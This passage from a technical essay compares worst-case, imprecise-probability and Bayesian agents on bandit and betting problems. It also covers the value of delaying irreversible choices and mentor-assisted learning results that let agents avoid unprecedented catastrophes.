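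The published results fit a 1% chance of triggering the trap on each pull and runs of 100 pulls. With those figures, each pull of the trapped arm yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm yields 0.4 less than a pull of the better one.

The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent shares their probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but has none for whether the world is risky. Instead, it chooses by the worst case across the safe and risky worlds. A greedy agent always takes the arm that currently looks best.

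| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Regret here counts the average loss from each pull, whether or not a catastrophe happens. A median of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, and 609.6 to about 63 pulls. This is what we would expect if the agent with the wrong prior kept pulling the arm with the higher usual reward and switched only after losing 1,000, a loss that can't happen in a safe world. Aryal and colleagues also tried a Bayesian agent that acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. With the wrong prior, it did only slightly better, with a median regret of 595.2 and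 a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

With the correct prior, the greedy Bayesian's results were identical to the worst-case agent's. When 99% of worlds were safe, the worst-case agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. That arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so the agent can never learn from pulling it that its caution is unnecessary.

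For a single pull by an agent that knows which arm has the higher reward, the expected losses from boldness and from caution are equal when the probability of a risky world is 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 0.04. A Bayesian agent whose prior on the risky world is only a little above 4% will therefore start out as careful as the worst-case agent. The worst-case rule helps designers who would have set that prior below 4% when risky worlds were really much more common. If they had been unsure and chosen 10%, the rule would have made little difference.

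Both agents had the risky world among their hypotheses. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case choice is robust to a wrong prior, but does not test whether it is robust to a missing hypothesis. If neither agent had included the risky world, the worst case would have been the worst of the safe worlds, and both would have pulled the better-paying arm. The loss of 1,000 is also not a trap in the strict sense, because the agent can still choose between the same two arms afterwards and learn from its mistake.

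A second experiment sets bounds on the reward probabilities but doesn't specify a distribution over them. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks both probabilities anew each round. The worst-case agent takes arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one combination of extreme probabilities. Some of these agents take arm 1 and may average only 0.3.

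This comparison favors the worst-case agent, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose arm 2, expecting 0.6 from it and 0.5 from arm 1. The worst-case agent would stay with arm 2 however often arm 1 gave a higher reward. The researchers defend this because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive, but if nobody is manipulating the rewards, the agent is ignoring useful evidence. They add that their program handles only problems with no lasting state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

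### When mistakes are cheap

An agent can lose a lot by being cautious even when no single mistake matters much. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) compares a standard Bayesian with agents that hold sets of probabilities, using simulated bets on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, described in their essay *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a player watches four tosses and may bet on the fifth at a price δ, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining pays 0. If the player's probability for heads is *p*, the expected value is *p* − δ for a bet on heads and δ − *p* for a bet on tails, so a player with a single probability nearly always finds one of them worth taking.

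Each test ran for 1,000 games, and the players remembered all earlier tosses. The coin's probability of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The standard player, nicknamed Stan, began by treating every bias as equally likely. The imprecise players began with a set of priors that ranged from strongly favoring heads to strongly favoring tails. They used nine decision rules, including maxmin, E-admissibility and minimax regret.

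Stan made more money on average than any of the imprecise players. Some of them matched it at some biases, but none did better. Stan was also the best at avoiding a net loss, which is what caution should protect against. An imprecise player that abstained early had no winnings to offset its later losses.

*Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (De Pretis, Peden and Radzvilas, 2024), a set of slides for what appears to be the same experiment, gives the priors, which help explain the result. The imprecise player's set of priors runs from Stan's prior plus 98 imaginary tails to Stan's prior plus 98 imaginary heads. Suppose 90 of the first 100 tosses land heads. Stan's probability for heads is then 91/102, or about 0.89, while the imprecise player's runs from 91/200 to 189/200, or about 0.46 to 0.95. At a price of 0.6, Stan bets on heads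 and expects to gain 0.29. A maxmin player abstains, as it does whenever the price falls inside its interval, which at this point is about half the time. If heads keep coming up at the same rate, the interval narrows to between 0.82 and 0.91 after 1,000 tosses, and the player abstains in only 9% of games. In the slides, maxmin earned the least of all the rules, while E-admissibility was among the best of the imprecise ones.

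In Dempster–Shafer theory, an agent combines pieces of evidence by a different rule, which gives bounds at least as tight as those from updating every prior in a set. In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions under ambiguity*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) gave players this rule and the same starting beliefs, and the dilemma remained.

The task suits Stan well because the bias never changes, so a small sample is a reliable guide, and because Stan's prior already covers every possible bias. A single-probability player that started from either end of the set would have learned just as slowly. Radzvilas and colleagues do not conclude that anyone should abandon sets of probabilities. A player with a narrower set would earn more, but the set would represent the player's initial ignorance less accurately. Their simulation also contains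 no traps and no missing hypotheses, so it measures how much wide sets reduce an agent's earnings when there is nothing to guard against.

### Keeping options open

Even an agent that isn't pessimistic can have reason to delay an irreversible choice. Suppose an irreversible project is equally likely to be worth 120 or −20. Starting it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 20 = 50. Waiting one period lowers the agent's payoff by 5 but reveals the project's value, so the agent can then start the project if it is worth 120 and drop it otherwise. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 55. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this advantage of waiting in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness.

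The advantage comes from maximizing expected utility over all available plans, including waiting, and it depends on the project being irreversible. If the agent could start now and undo a bad result at a total loss of 5, starting would be worth 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 5 = 57.5, and there would be no reason to wait.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent learns enough. If the delay reveals nothing, the agent faces the same choice one period later and has lost 5, so waiting is worth 45. Suppose instead that the delay brings a forecast that is right with probability *q*, whether the true outcome is good or bad, and the agent goes ahead only if the forecast is favorable. Waiting is then worth 0.5*q* × 120 − 0.5(1 − *q*) × 20 − 5 = 70*q* − 15. This exceeds 50, the value of acting immediately, only when *q* is above 13/14, or about 0.93.

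Waiting can also be irreversible. If the opportunity disappears, the agent is left with a loss of 5. If it survives with probability *s*, waiting is worth 60*s* − 5, which beats starting now only when *s* is above 11/12. The robot faces this risk because the water is rising. If it could wait and find out whether the bridge is sound, its choice would be worth 92, compared with 70 for crossing at once. But if there is a probability *f* that both routes will flood while it waits, leaving it on the bank with 30, waiting is worth 92 − 62*f*. That is better than crossing at once only when *f* is below about 0.35, even if the delay does no other harm.

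An agent that has considered only the outcome worth 120 sees the delay as nothing but a loss of 5. A catch-all hypothesis, which covers outcomes the agent hasn't listed, can give it a reason to wait. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to some unlisted outcome worth −100, and expects the delay to reveal it in time to avoid it. Starting now is worth 0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 100 = 98, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 120 − 5 = 103. But the agent has to believe that the delay will reveal the danger in time, and it may have little evidence for that.

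### Learning from an adviser

Waiting doesn't help with a danger that only experience can reveal, but the agent may be able to use someone else's experience. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches.

Kosoy assumes that the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves. The environment has finitely many states. The adviser never enters a trap, and in every state it has at least some small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

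The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for it over a stretch of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis still on its list, the adviser might take that action in the current state. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, because the adviser never takes one that does. Otherwise, the agent delegates the choice to the adviser. For instance, a robot guided by a local ferryman could cross a bridge alone once every remaining hypothesis implied that he sometimes crosses it in the same conditions. The agent also drops hypotheses whose probability has fallen too low. This speeds up learning but carries a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis, in which case the agent could mistake a trap for a safe action.

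Kosoy proved that the agent's average regret per round shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of its planning horizon, and that the number of times it delegates to its adviser grows at the same rate. A horizon 10,000 times as long cuts the bound on average regret to a tenth and allows about ten times as many delegations. The agent can end up doing much better than its adviser. In a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, even an adviser who acts at random meets the proof's conditions. But doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound on regret.

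### Pessimism and precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of hypotheses and an environment whose behavior may depend on everything that has happened so far. Their agent takes its most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, a setting between 0 and 1 (for example, 0.95). It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward across those models and follows the plan with the highest score.

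A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so this one also has a mentor who can act for it. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would get more reward in that world than the agent's worst-case value, by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act if its worst-case value is zero for every plan. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

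Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let *E* be such an event, let *w* be the prior probability of the true world-model, and consider a twin of that model that behaves identically until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Let *c* be the ratio of the twin's prior probability to *w*. Then

P(the agent never causes *E* for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

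Until *E* happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, the twin is very likely to stay in the set of models the agent guards against. Causing *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent, or even to have thought of it. Each twin makes a particular unprecedented event fatal, so the twins treat options differently and can change the robot's choice, which the hypothesis that allows anything couldn't do. Suppose no delivery robot has ever crossed after the river suddenly stopped rising. A pessimistic enough robot would probably not be the first to cross then, even if it had never thought of log jams. But taking the detour and staying might both be just as unprecedented. The robot would then have to call its mentor,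 and might not get an answer before the water arrived.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1, β must be at least 0.99995 to keep the probability of causing *E* below 5%. With β at 0.95, the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent took over.

The results also require the true environment to be on the agent's list, along with a twin for every event. An embedded agent can't count on this, for the reasons given in the second section. In general, nobody could compute the agent's beliefs, and the results on performance and requests for help hold only in the limit. The theorem also doesn't rule out the mentor causing *E*. A human mentor might avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to stumble on. If the agent began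 that sequence, the mentor might not recognize the danger.

### When no situation repeats

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor for help at a rate that doesn't fall over time or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. In that case, the agent can safely ask less and less often.

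Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues later extended the positive result to maximizing reward in environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same situation twice. Their agent works out what it would do by default, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one that is close enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. As the run gets longer, its average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking falls toward zero. The agent doesn't need a prior over environments or a list of possible dangers.

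The method requires a good measure of similarity instead of a complete list. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to place the two spots far apart.

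An agent may need to ask for help more often when situations are described in more detail. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests over *T* steps grows in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests when *n* is 1 and about 530,000 when *n* is 10.

A robot that compared trips only by water level and load, so that it could ask its mentor less often, would not notice anything unusual if the river suddenly stopped rising. It would find many similar trips on which its mentor had crossed safely, and it would cross without asking.
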